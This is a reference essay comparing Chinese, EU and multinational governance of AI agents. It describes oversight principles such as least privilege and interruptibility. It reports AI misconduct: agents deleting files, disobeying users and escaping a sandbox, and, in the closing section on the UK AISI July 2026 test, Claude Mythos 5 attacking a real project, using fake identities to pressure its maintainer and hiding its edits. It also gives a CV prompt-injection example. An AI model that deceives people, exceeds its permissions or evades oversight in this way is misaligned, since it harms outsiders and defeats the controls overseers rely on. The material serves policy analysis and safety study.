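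Twenty-eight of the 38 numbered items in the Opinions concern technology, standards, uses and markets, and the other ten concern safety and governance. This balance reflects an earlier target. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

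The 19 settings where the three bodies want agents used range from diagnosing crop pests to running power grids. In several, agents would take part in decisions about people, such as credit approval, administrative permits and the review of evidence in court. Another setting is online content, where the tasks include "public opinion guidance". To speed adoption, the Opinions also propose app stores for agents, pilot programmes, and open-source software that works with open-source chips and operating systems. Officials are to proceed "from the easy to the difficult", as translated by the newsletter Sinocism.

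### Limits and harms

A CAC official named three risks that come with agents' autonomy and wide permissions: leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour. The Opinions list many more, including technical risks such as poisoned data and weaknesses in the tools an agent calls, and misuse such as fraud, automated attacks and false information. The three bodies also warn of addiction and emotional dependence among children and the elderly, and of agents that use data or a human-like manner to exploit people. They want agents to conform to "mainstream societal values", so an agent could breach the policy through the views it expresses even if it served its user well.

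The three bodies mainly limit agents by calling for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. A shopping assistant might compare prices alone, need authorisation to pay, and leave any decision about a loan to the user. The Opinions do not assign particular actions to these classes, so it remains unclear whether an agent may, for example, delete files without asking. Users also keep the final say over what an agent does autonomously, but this is of little use after an action that cannot be undone, such as sending an email.

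Regulation will depend on where an agent is used. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant industry regulator will decide which uses to permit, and can require companies to file details of an agent, test it or recall it. For office work and entertainment, the three bodies rely mainly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects finance, health care, courts and public security to face the strictest rules. The government also wants more agents in these sectors. A recall would be simple for an agent that runs on its maker's servers, but much harder for open-source software that thousands of people have copied.

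Geopolitechs summarises China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It adds that many Chinese experts find American fears of runaway agents exaggerated, because people can always cap an agent's computing power, spending and permissions. The July breach at Hugging Face is evidence against relying on such caps, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment designed to restrict them.

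### Registration

The three bodies propose to "explore" platforms for registering agents. Such a platform would give each agent a digital identity, let others search for it and record its claimed capabilities. It would also hold information on the agent's developer, operation, protocols and compliance certificates. The platform would thus help agents find one another and help officials trace them.

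The Opinions do not specify who would run the platforms, whether registration would be compulsory or what would happen to an unregistered agent. The technical groundwork for registration is further along. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that China released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and call outside tools. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes the aim as lowering costs and improving security so that more businesses adopt agents. A common identity format would also make a register of agents possible.

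### The OpenClaw warnings and TC260

Two months before the Opinions, Chinese authorities had to respond to the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Users reported that agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. On 10 March the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, warned that attackers could take over entire systems through badly configured copies, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some had to tell their superiors about existing copies so that security staff could check and possibly remove them, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at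 Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports.

On 13 March a centre under the Ministry of Public Security reported that, by default, many copies of OpenClaw accepted connections from any internet address, required no login for remote access and could store access keys and chat records unencrypted. The centre also warned that an agent might ignore its user's instructions or exceed its permissions without an attacker's involvement. On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association advised individuals to run OpenClaw only on a separate device or in an isolated environment, without administrator rights or sensitive personal data. Cui (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that they also advised businesses, developers and cloud providers.

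TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned such advice into more general guidance. Its draft of 31 March dealt with "OpenClaw class" agents, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*. The final version, issued on 1 July, covers the deployment and use of agents in general. It covers the stages from an agent's first assessment to its removal from service, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. TC260 then consulted for two weeks on another guide, on security in interactions between agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*.

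TC260 has also published a research report on which standards agents need. It mainly addresses near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The committee proposes eight new standards and gives six priority over the next one to two years. They cover security testing, connections between agents, collaboration among agents and the classification of uses by risk. The report also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control of agents. In September, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had since flagged loss-of-control risks explicitly.

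### Which Chinese texts bind

| Text | Date in 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Notices against OpenClaw | March | Instructions to the state bodies and companies that received them |
| CNCERT's OpenClaw guidelines | 22 March | Advice |
| Implementation Opinions | 8 May | Policy for officials to carry out, with no start date or penalties of its own |
| TC260's guideline on deployment and use | 1 July | Guidance on working within existing laws |
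| Interim Measures on humanlike AI services | 15 July | Binding on the services they cover |
| Industry convention on agents | 4 November | Voluntary pledge |

The Opinions could lead to binding rules, because they support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security. Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information already apply to agents. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 also calls for faster work on AI laws.

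The Interim Measures had effects before they took force. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba announced they would disable custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps. But the measures target services that imitate people for sustained emotional interaction. They exclude workplace assistants and customer service bots, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), so they do not cover most agents that handle email, payments or files at work.

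Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and a research institute under the industry ministry, issued the convention. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments on security, user protection and faster deployment in industry. The Opinions had encouraged companies to write such rules for themselves.

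Courts may put more pressure on companies than these pledges do. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to generative AI software. Harm alone does not make a provider liable, but according to official commentary, developers and providers owe more care when a system is more autonomous. The user with the unwanted plane ticket to Japan might therefore have to pay for it if every company had taken proper care.

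### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The AI Act applies to agents partly through rules based on an AI system's purpose and partly through rules for the model inside it. Under the Act, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the "provider", even if it built the system on somebody else's model. An employer that uses the system at work is a "deployer".

The EU AI Act bans any AI system, whatever its purpose, that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. The European Commission advises that agents may need built-in safeguards to avoid this. Among the systems it allows, the Act sets the strictest rules for those with "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, education and access to essential services.

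The second route covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a high level of autonomy or access to tools can be decisive. The model's developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers should also consider how the model behaves when it powers an agent.

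### Four duties for high-risk agents

Suppose a company sells an agent built to screen job applications. It reads CVs, looks up former employers, ranks the candidates and emails the results. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so four of its articles would affect how the company builds the agent.

Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and test the result. For this agent, the risks include bias against people with career breaks, and prompt injection by a candidate who hides "rank me first" in white text on a CV. A provider has more to foresee with an agent that chooses its own steps than with a program that follows fixed ones.

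Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. A log of only the final ranking would not show why a candidate came last. An investigator would also need to see which pages the agent read and what it inferred from them. The article does not mention tool calls or plans, so technical standards will have to define how much an agent must record.

Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the system's output and use it properly. The employer should learn, for instance, that the agent is less accurate with foreign qualifications. This duty helps the recruiter directly and the candidate only indirectly.

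Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These measures suit a system that recommends a shortlist of candidates. If the agent also sends the rejections, a stop button helps only the candidates it has not yet emailed, so the provider would need to require human approval before the emails go out.

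### What applies in December 2026

None of those four duties is in force yet for a recruitment agent. Lawmakers postponed the rules for such uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force |
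| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | In force, after extra time until December for systems already on the market |
| Articles 9, 12, 13 and 14 for uses such as employment | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Commission (2026) issued guidelines on the transparency duties. The guidelines name agents as an example of interactive AI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. A provider need not add a notice if it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI,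 but the Commission reads this exception narrowly, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. An agent that emails a hotel in polished prose would therefore probably have to disclose that it is AI.

The European Commission's broader advice on agents is a short answer on its help site, which it calls preliminary. It has also invited bids for technical work on testing the safety and security of agents. In January it promised guidance during 2026 on how to classify high-risk systems, according to its *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). Classification is the main point of dispute over agents.

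### A general-purpose agent and a hiring task

The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient for agents. In *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), the law firm ECIJA takes this as confirmation that agents are "fully covered". On this view, agents need no category of their own because the danger comes from what people use them for. A law tied to one definition of "agent" might also become outdated quickly.

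The opposing argument is that the Act classifies systems by a purpose fixed in advance, while a general-purpose agent gets its purpose from each new instruction. The high-risk rules may not cover the agent because its provider did not sell it for a high-risk use, and the model rules may not cover it because the harm is too small to be systemic. *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, by Signé and Yee Amezaga, also describes agents as straining existing models of governance.

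Suppose an employer gives its staff a general office agent that can read files and send email. A manager uploads 200 job applications and tells the agent to choose ten people for interview and reject the rest. The agent is now doing the same work as a purpose-built recruitment agent.

The rules for models give the candidates little protection, because the dangers the developer must look for are on the scale of major cyberattacks or loss of control and don't include an unfair shortlist at one company. The rules for systems depend on the system's "intended purpose", as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the provider advertised the agent for screening applicants, it would be high-risk from the start. If the provider described it only as an office assistant, it probably would not be, even though some managers would foreseeably use it for hiring.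 Article 9 requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse only if a system already counts as high-risk.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The employer would then be responsible for risk management, logging and human oversight, so the Commission is right, on paper, that somebody is responsible.

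The employer is badly placed to do this work because it did not build the agent and may not know that one manager's request has made it a provider. The original provider must normally help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer without the documents it needs to fulfil its duties. The Agentic AI Foundation advises companies to document an agent's job and where its output will be used. This works for the purpose-built recruitment agent but is harder for an office assistant, which may get a new job several times a day.

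The problem is harder if the manager gives a vaguer instruction, such as "deal with my inbox", and the agent decides by itself to rank the job applications it finds there and decline the weakest. Article 25 covers cases where somebody changes a system's purpose, but here nobody chose to use the agent for recruitment. A court might still hold the employer responsible for giving the agent such broad access. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by stating in its guidance when an instruction changes a system's purpose, and whether an agent counts as intended for hiring tasks if its provider does not block them.

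The argument over classification does not yet affect a candidate whom the agent rejects in December 2026. The transparency rules may entitle her to know that AI wrote to her, but they do not entitle her to a fair ranking. The GDPR is her best protection against a decision that no person reviewed.

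## Where the frameworks agree

Chinese officials, European lawmakers and American companies approach agents differently, but much of their practical advice is similar. The widest comparison so far is the *Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management*, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published in July as part of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They found governments and companies converging on ten principles. Some now come with detailed technical rules, but others are still mostly shared terms.

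### The Singapore Consensus and its companion report

The Consensus grew out of a conference on AI safety research that Singapore organised in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The main report sets research priorities in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The companion report covers what developers, deployers and cloud companies can already do about agents.

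Bengio and colleagues compared what developers do, as shown in research papers and company publications, with what authorities require or recommend in laws, standards and official guidance. The initial list of hazards came from the six security agencies' joint guidance, a research report by China's TC260, a top-ten list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), and academic papers. The contributors matched each hazard to a principle that would reduce it, then revised the text through several rounds of written comments and meetings.

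The table explains the ten principles with hypothetical examples based on the agent that files expense claims.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can do only what its present task needs | It can open the receipts but not the payroll |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom | The expense system records that an agent acted for the employee |
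| Auditability | Authorised people can reconstruct what the agent did | An auditor can match each claim to a receipt |
| Validated deployment | The agent passes tests that suit its autonomy and setting | The company tries it on old claims first |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks, or detects them and recovers | Hidden text on a receipt does not redirect a payment |
| Multi-agent stability | Agents that work well alone do not fail together | One agent's invented exchange rate does not spread to the budget |
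| Runtime assurance | The agent keeps behaving as it did when it passed its tests | An alarm sounds if its pattern of claims changes |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent, and it cannot prevent them | The employee can halt it and withdraw a claim |
| Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted | It explains why it filed a dinner under client entertainment |
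| Human oversight | People make decisions at set points, depending on the risk | Someone approves any claim above a certain sum |

An agent can be auditable without being legible, for instance if its log is complete but too long for anyone to follow.

### The limits of the finding

Bengio and colleagues describe the agreement as "thinner" than in more established areas of AI risk, and call their findings exploratory. The agreement is strongest on the first three principles, which concern how developers design an agent, and where companies have adopted similar technical practices as well as similar principles. There are fewer established methods for testing agents before release. Multi-agent stability is among the newest principles, and companies want to protect commercial secrets, which makes it harder to test their agents together.

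European, American and Chinese documents all call for legible AI systems, meaning systems that people can understand, but no one yet knows how to meet this requirement. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so authorities can agree on the requirement and still be unable to tell whether a particular explanation is true.

The method also favours agreement, because Bengio and colleagues illustrate each principle with documents that support it and do not count how many of the frameworks they consulted leave it out. Some of the support is indirect. For traceable identity, they cite Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to use them properly. They acknowledge that the article formally covers only those systems, but treat identity as a foundation for the transparency it requires. That is a reasonable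 reading of what agents will need, but it is weaker evidence than a law requiring agent identities.

### Least privilege

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed banning some agent actions outright and requiring a person's approval for others. This is close to least privilege, though they didn't use the term. A ban on controlling weapons, for example, applies to every task, whereas least privilege changes the agent's access from task to task. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless count the paper as an example of least privilege.

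By 2026 the advice was much more specific. IMDA tells organisations to limit the tools each agent can use and to enforce the limit through authentication and authorisation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want credentials to expire, every request to be checked afresh, and agents to be unable to change their own permissions. If an agent delegates work to another, the permission it passes on should expire and leave a record of who granted it. In March 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology likewise recommended least privilege and told deployers not to give agents administrator rights.

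Competing companies have built similar restrictions into their products. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code restricts both files and network access, because a hijacked agent could use either one to bypass a restriction on the other. OpenAI's Codex has no network access by default and can edit files only in the active workspace. The Chinese developer DeepSeek runs agents in sandboxes that it can make stricter for more sensitive work. Alibaba, Cisco and Okta have jointly drafted a specification for passing limited permissions along a chain of agents.

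Agreement at this level of detail is useful because an outsider can check whether a company has followed the advice. An auditor in Singapore, Sydney or Shenzhen could look up which credentials the expenses agent holds, wait until it has filed the claims, and see whether the credentials still work.

Deciding which permissions a task needs remains hard. "File these six receipts" implies a short list, but an agent told to "deal with my inbox" might need access to the calendar, access to the customer database or permission to send money. Credentials that expire at the end of the task do little to protect the user if the task has no clear end.

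Responsibility for setting the limits is also divided. Bengio and colleagues want agent developers to tie permissions to tasks, deployers to decide when the agent must ask for more access, and cloud platforms to provide isolated environments. Someone who installs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw at home may have to do the deployer's part alone. Huawei Cloud warns these users not to save time by granting permissions with a single click. No enforceable regulation yet requires least privilege for agents, so following this advice is voluntary.

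### Human oversight

The definition of human oversight in the companion report is much broader and covers approving an action in advance, watching the agent work, reviewing a batch of actions and supervising the agent with help from another AI system. An agent could satisfy the principle by stopping for approval before every payment or by having an employee check its payments once a week. IMDA describes a similar range, from a person who approves every step to one who only observes while the agent works and may audit its actions afterwards.

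Bengio and colleagues find that companies have settled on a common mechanism in which the agent pauses, presents the proposed action and continues only after a person has made a recorded decision. They differ over when to use it. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025, prompts the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it visits sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets developers choose which uses of a tool require a person to approve, edit or reject the action.

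The differences become clearer for a single action. Suppose an agent is about to send a routine email to a customer.

| Source | Who chooses the approval points | Does the email need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | The deployer or the user, by a method still to be worked out | Only if a mistake would be too serious to risk |
| IMDA | The organisation, though users can add limits | Probably, because sending a message is irreversible |
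| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Designers or operators, never the agent | Possibly, because one of their examples is data leaving the network |
| OpenAI's Operator | OpenAI | Probably, and the user must also watch |
| LangChain's software | The developer of the agent | Only if the developer has set it to |

These documents also leave open who should give the approval. A user can protect her own interests, but may approve something that harms someone else. If the expenses agent proposes splitting a hotel bill into two claims to get round the nightly cap, the employee may agree, while someone in the finance department would probably refuse. Both arrangements count as "human in the loop" oversight, but only approval by the finance department protects the company.

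The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners let only people decide when an agent needs approval, whereas Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure, which leaves part of that decision to the model. A deployer can combine the two by setting fixed approval points and letting the agent ask additional questions. But if a deployer removes the fixed points because the agent usually asks when it should, nothing will stop the agent when it is confident and wrong.

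The frameworks have made less progress on what to do when people approve requests without reading them. Shavit and colleagues asked in 2023 whether minimum review times would stop approval from turning into a "rubber stamp", and how to measure whether oversight was meaningful. IMDA's second version suggests measuring rejection rates and response times. In its advice to the US government, Microsoft proposed sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions.

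Bengio and colleagues favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent that has proved reliable needs fewer approvals. This would reduce approval fatigue, but a long record of success also causes automation bias. The record may be misleading if it depends on the same reviewers. Once they stop reading, they miss mistakes, so the agent appears more reliable and is given still more autonomy. To avoid this, a company would need evidence from another source, such as regular checks of completed work by people who did not approve it.

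### Whether the agreement is independent

When several sources have "independently" adopted or recommended a control, Bengio and colleagues treat this as a sign of convergence. Agreement among ten authors is good evidence if they reached the same conclusion separately, but much weaker if eight of them copied the other two.

The frameworks often borrow from one another and from common sources. Shavit and colleagues follow Chan and colleagues in using the term "agentic AI systems", and cite the same paper when they group problems into failures, vulnerabilities and abuses. They also thank outside academics for advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list almost the same four properties as Chan and colleagues but do not cite them. Raji and Bashir observe that many authors, including Chan and colleagues, rely on the account of autonomy in a textbook by Russell and Norvig.

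IMDA consulted companies on its framework and adapted its diagram of an agent partly from Anthropic. It cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for its levels of human involvement and the World Economic Forum for the distinction between action-space and autonomy.

The companion report is closely linked to the documents it compares, because staff of the companies and governments that published many of them contributed to the Consensus. Lee Wan Sie of IMDA sat on the steering committee, and other IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing. IMDA's framework or its OpenClaw case study is among the official sources for six of the ten principles. One of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that co-wrote a framework supporting three of the principles. Chris Meserole, whom OpenAI's researchers thanked for advice in 2023, represented the Frontier Model Forum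 on the steering committee.

In the companion report, these organisations are partly describing their own advice. It is also unsurprising that the report matches the joint security guidance, since that guidance was one source for the list of hazards. None of this shows that anyone exaggerated the agreement, and experts on agents are the natural people to invite.

A different explanation is that the frameworks recommend the same controls because those controls all come from computer security. Engineers used least privilege, access logs and isolated environments long before language models existed. Both IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate treat agents as software with largely familiar weaknesses. On this account, a Chinese ministry and an American company could give the same advice without reading each other's, because their engineers had learned the same principles.

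The pattern of agreement fits this explanation well. Bengio and colleagues find more compatible tools for principles that come from established security engineering, and more unsolved problems where agents create new difficulties, as in multi-agent systems. We would have less reason to expect this pattern if the agreement came mainly from copying. The dates also count against the idea that the conference produced the consensus, since Singapore's framework and the Chinese ministry's advice on least privilege both appeared before May 2026.

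When frameworks repeat inherited advice rather than reach it independently, their agreement adds little support for it. Its strength comes from long use on ordinary software. If agents break an assumption behind the old controls, the frameworks could all be wrong in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents.

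Least privilege is probably less vulnerable to this problem than human oversight is. An agent without access to the payroll cannot change it, whatever its goals, as long as the restriction holds. Human approval fails once the person stops reading what they approve. Where companies have tested a control on their own agents and published the failures, their results are better evidence of how well it works than another endorsement is.

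### Agreement on controls and agreement on harms

Two organisations can recommend the same control for different reasons. For example, security agencies and data protection authorities both ask for narrower access for agents. They can agree on the permission settings but still disagree about which harm matters more, or whether an agent should do the task at all.

The hazards in the companion report partly obscure this difference, because two of them describe a missing control more than an injury to anyone. One is that nobody records an agent's actions, which corresponds to the principle of auditability. The other is that nobody can stop a harmful action, which corresponds to interruptibility. People who disagree about whether manipulation or job losses are serious risks of agents could still accept both hazards.

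Bengio and colleagues state that their controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, not agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as engineered. Runtime assurance, for example, compares an agent's behaviour with how it behaved when it passed its tests, so it can detect a goal that changes later. It would not detect a goal that was already wrong during testing, because the agent's behaviour would still match the baseline.

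Better tests could catch some of these agents before release. The companion report mentions Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in realistic situations for behaviour such as power-seeking or self-preservation. But a model that recognises a test may hide its goals, and the main report of the Consensus lists evaluations that work on such models as a research priority. The contributors agree that misaligned goals are a problem, but have not yet agreed on a set of practices for managing them.

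The companion report also leaves out harm that spreads through society to people not involved in operating an agent. Bengio and colleagues say this can happen even if an agent satisfies all ten principles. For example, if thousands of gym members have assistants that book popular classes the moment booking opens, members without an assistant will find those classes full, even though each assistant keeps to its permissions, logs what it does and gets its user's approval.

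## Which harms each framework stresses and omits

Frameworks that recommend the same controls can differ over which harms those controls should prevent. The table compares eight of the main documents on nine harms. A harm is "central" if the document devotes a substantial part of its analysis or advice to it, "mentioned" if the document discusses it only through an example or under another heading, and "absent" if it gets no more than a passing remark.

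The table's coding is this reference's own reading, and another reader would change some cells. For instance, OpenAI's 2023 white paper names vulnerability to attackers as one of three basic kinds of problem, but none of its seven practices protects an agent against hijacking, so the table lists hijacking as "mentioned".

| Harm | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues (OpenAI) | Gabriel and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Anthropic | IMDA (Singapore) | Six security agencies | China's Opinions | EU AI Act |
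|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken or unauthorised action | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Hijacking by attackers | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Deliberate misuse | Absent | Central | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central |
| Misaligned goals and loss of control | Central | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
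| Manipulation or dependence of the user | Mentioned | Absent | Central | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Central |
| Harm to third parties | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central |
| Multi-agent risk | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned | Absent |
| Job loss and concentrated power | Central | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
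| Gaps in accountability | Central | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central |

The comparison depends partly on which documents it uses. The OpenAI column covers only the white paper, and adding the company's May 2026 framework for regulators would make loss of control and harmful manipulation central. Anthropic's column combines its principles with its advice to NIST. Privacy has no row because most leaks come from a mistaken action or an attack, so the table leaves out the data protection authorities, who care about privacy even when nothing leaks. Length also affects which harms a document covers, since Gabriel and colleagues had room for a chapter on almost every harm, while Anthropic had room for five principles.

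### Patterns across the columns

All eight documents cover mistaken or unauthorised actions, and six make them central. Only two documents, by Chan and colleagues and by Gabriel and colleagues, make job loss and concentrated power central. Shavit and colleagues and IMDA briefly discuss effects on work, and the other four documents omit the subject.

These harms differ from the ones that every document covers because they can occur when an agent works as intended. If an agent books an appointment on the wrong date, it has malfunctioned, and an approval point might have prevented the error. But least privilege, logs and a stop button would not save the job of an accountant whose work an agent does well enough to replace her. A document that consists mainly of such controls therefore has no obvious place to address job loss.

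People who build agents seem to rank harms in a similar order. *The Perils of Agency* reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who worked on products with agents. Nineteen raised inaccurate models, whose errors compound over a long task. Ten raised attacks on, or damage to, the tools and systems an agent connects to, and eight raised agents that break the rules their developers set. The developers generally put risks to the product and the business ahead of job displacement and users' privacy. Because they all worked at IBM, the study doesn't show how common this order is elsewhere.

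The EU AI Act, Google DeepMind's ethics study and the Chinese policy all cover manipulation and dependence, while OpenAI's white paper, Anthropic's principles and the security agencies' guidance omit them. Both groups include company and government documents, so the type of source does not predict whether a document covers these harms.

A document's date is a better guide to how fully it covers multi-agent risk. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023, and EU lawmakers finished the AI Act in 2024, before many organisations ran groups of agents. IMDA gave the subject much more room in May 2026 than in January. The ethics study is an exception because it dates from April 2024 but has a chapter on cooperation between assistants.

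The usual division into academic, developer and government documents is a poor guide to which harms a document stresses or omits. The security agencies and Anthropic have the same code in seven of nine rows, while the agencies and IMDA, all of them public bodies, agree in only three. Gabriel and colleagues mostly worked at Google, yet their column matches that of Chan and colleagues in four rows and OpenAI's in two. Recoding two or three cells would change these counts, but they suggest that a document's purpose, such as securing an agent, predicts its coverage of harms better than its publisher does.

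### Stated limits and silences

A gap is less of a problem if the document states it, because readers then know to look elsewhere for what is missing. Hammond and colleagues stated the limits of their report on multi-agent risk, NIST stated the limits of its questions to developers, and OpenAI stated the limits of its framework for regulators.

In most of the 12 cells marked "absent", the framework leaves out the harm without explanation. Anthropic's five principles, for example, don't mention dependence on an agent. The company may think this is a problem for chatbots, or that another of its policies covers it, but a deployer who uses the principles as a checklist cannot tell. The omission of jobs from the security agencies' guidance is easier to interpret, because cyber security agencies aren't expected to set employment policy. This omission does no harm as long as readers remember who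 wrote the guidance, but a company that adopts the guidance as its whole policy on agents would leave out jobs too.

The AI Act's omission of groups of agents matters more because the European Commission maintains that the Act's existing definitions are enough to cover agents. That may be true of individual agents, but if two pricing agents from different companies learn to keep prices high, each could comply with the Act. The Act has no duty that applies to the pair, so the problem would be left to competition law.

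A framework may also omit a harm because little was known about it at the time. Prompt injection was still a new idea when Chan and colleagues wrote, and few agents were reading email from strangers. Those reasons would not justify omitting it from a framework published in 2026.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. Companies do not offer models to the public in this form.

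In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Separately, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

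AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The behaviour began on 25 July. Nothing was monitoring the exercise itself, but AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI had also not told them to leave outsiders alone. It had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The exercise was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. This cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because they also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.

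### Two explanations of the behaviour

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. In its October assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

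Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested the idea of motivated reasoning in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by recreating the incident with a simulated internet. They restarted the agent from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued attacking in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

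When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly use them too. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported a conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. This is fairly good evidence of motivated reasoning, although it relies on what the models wrote about themselves.

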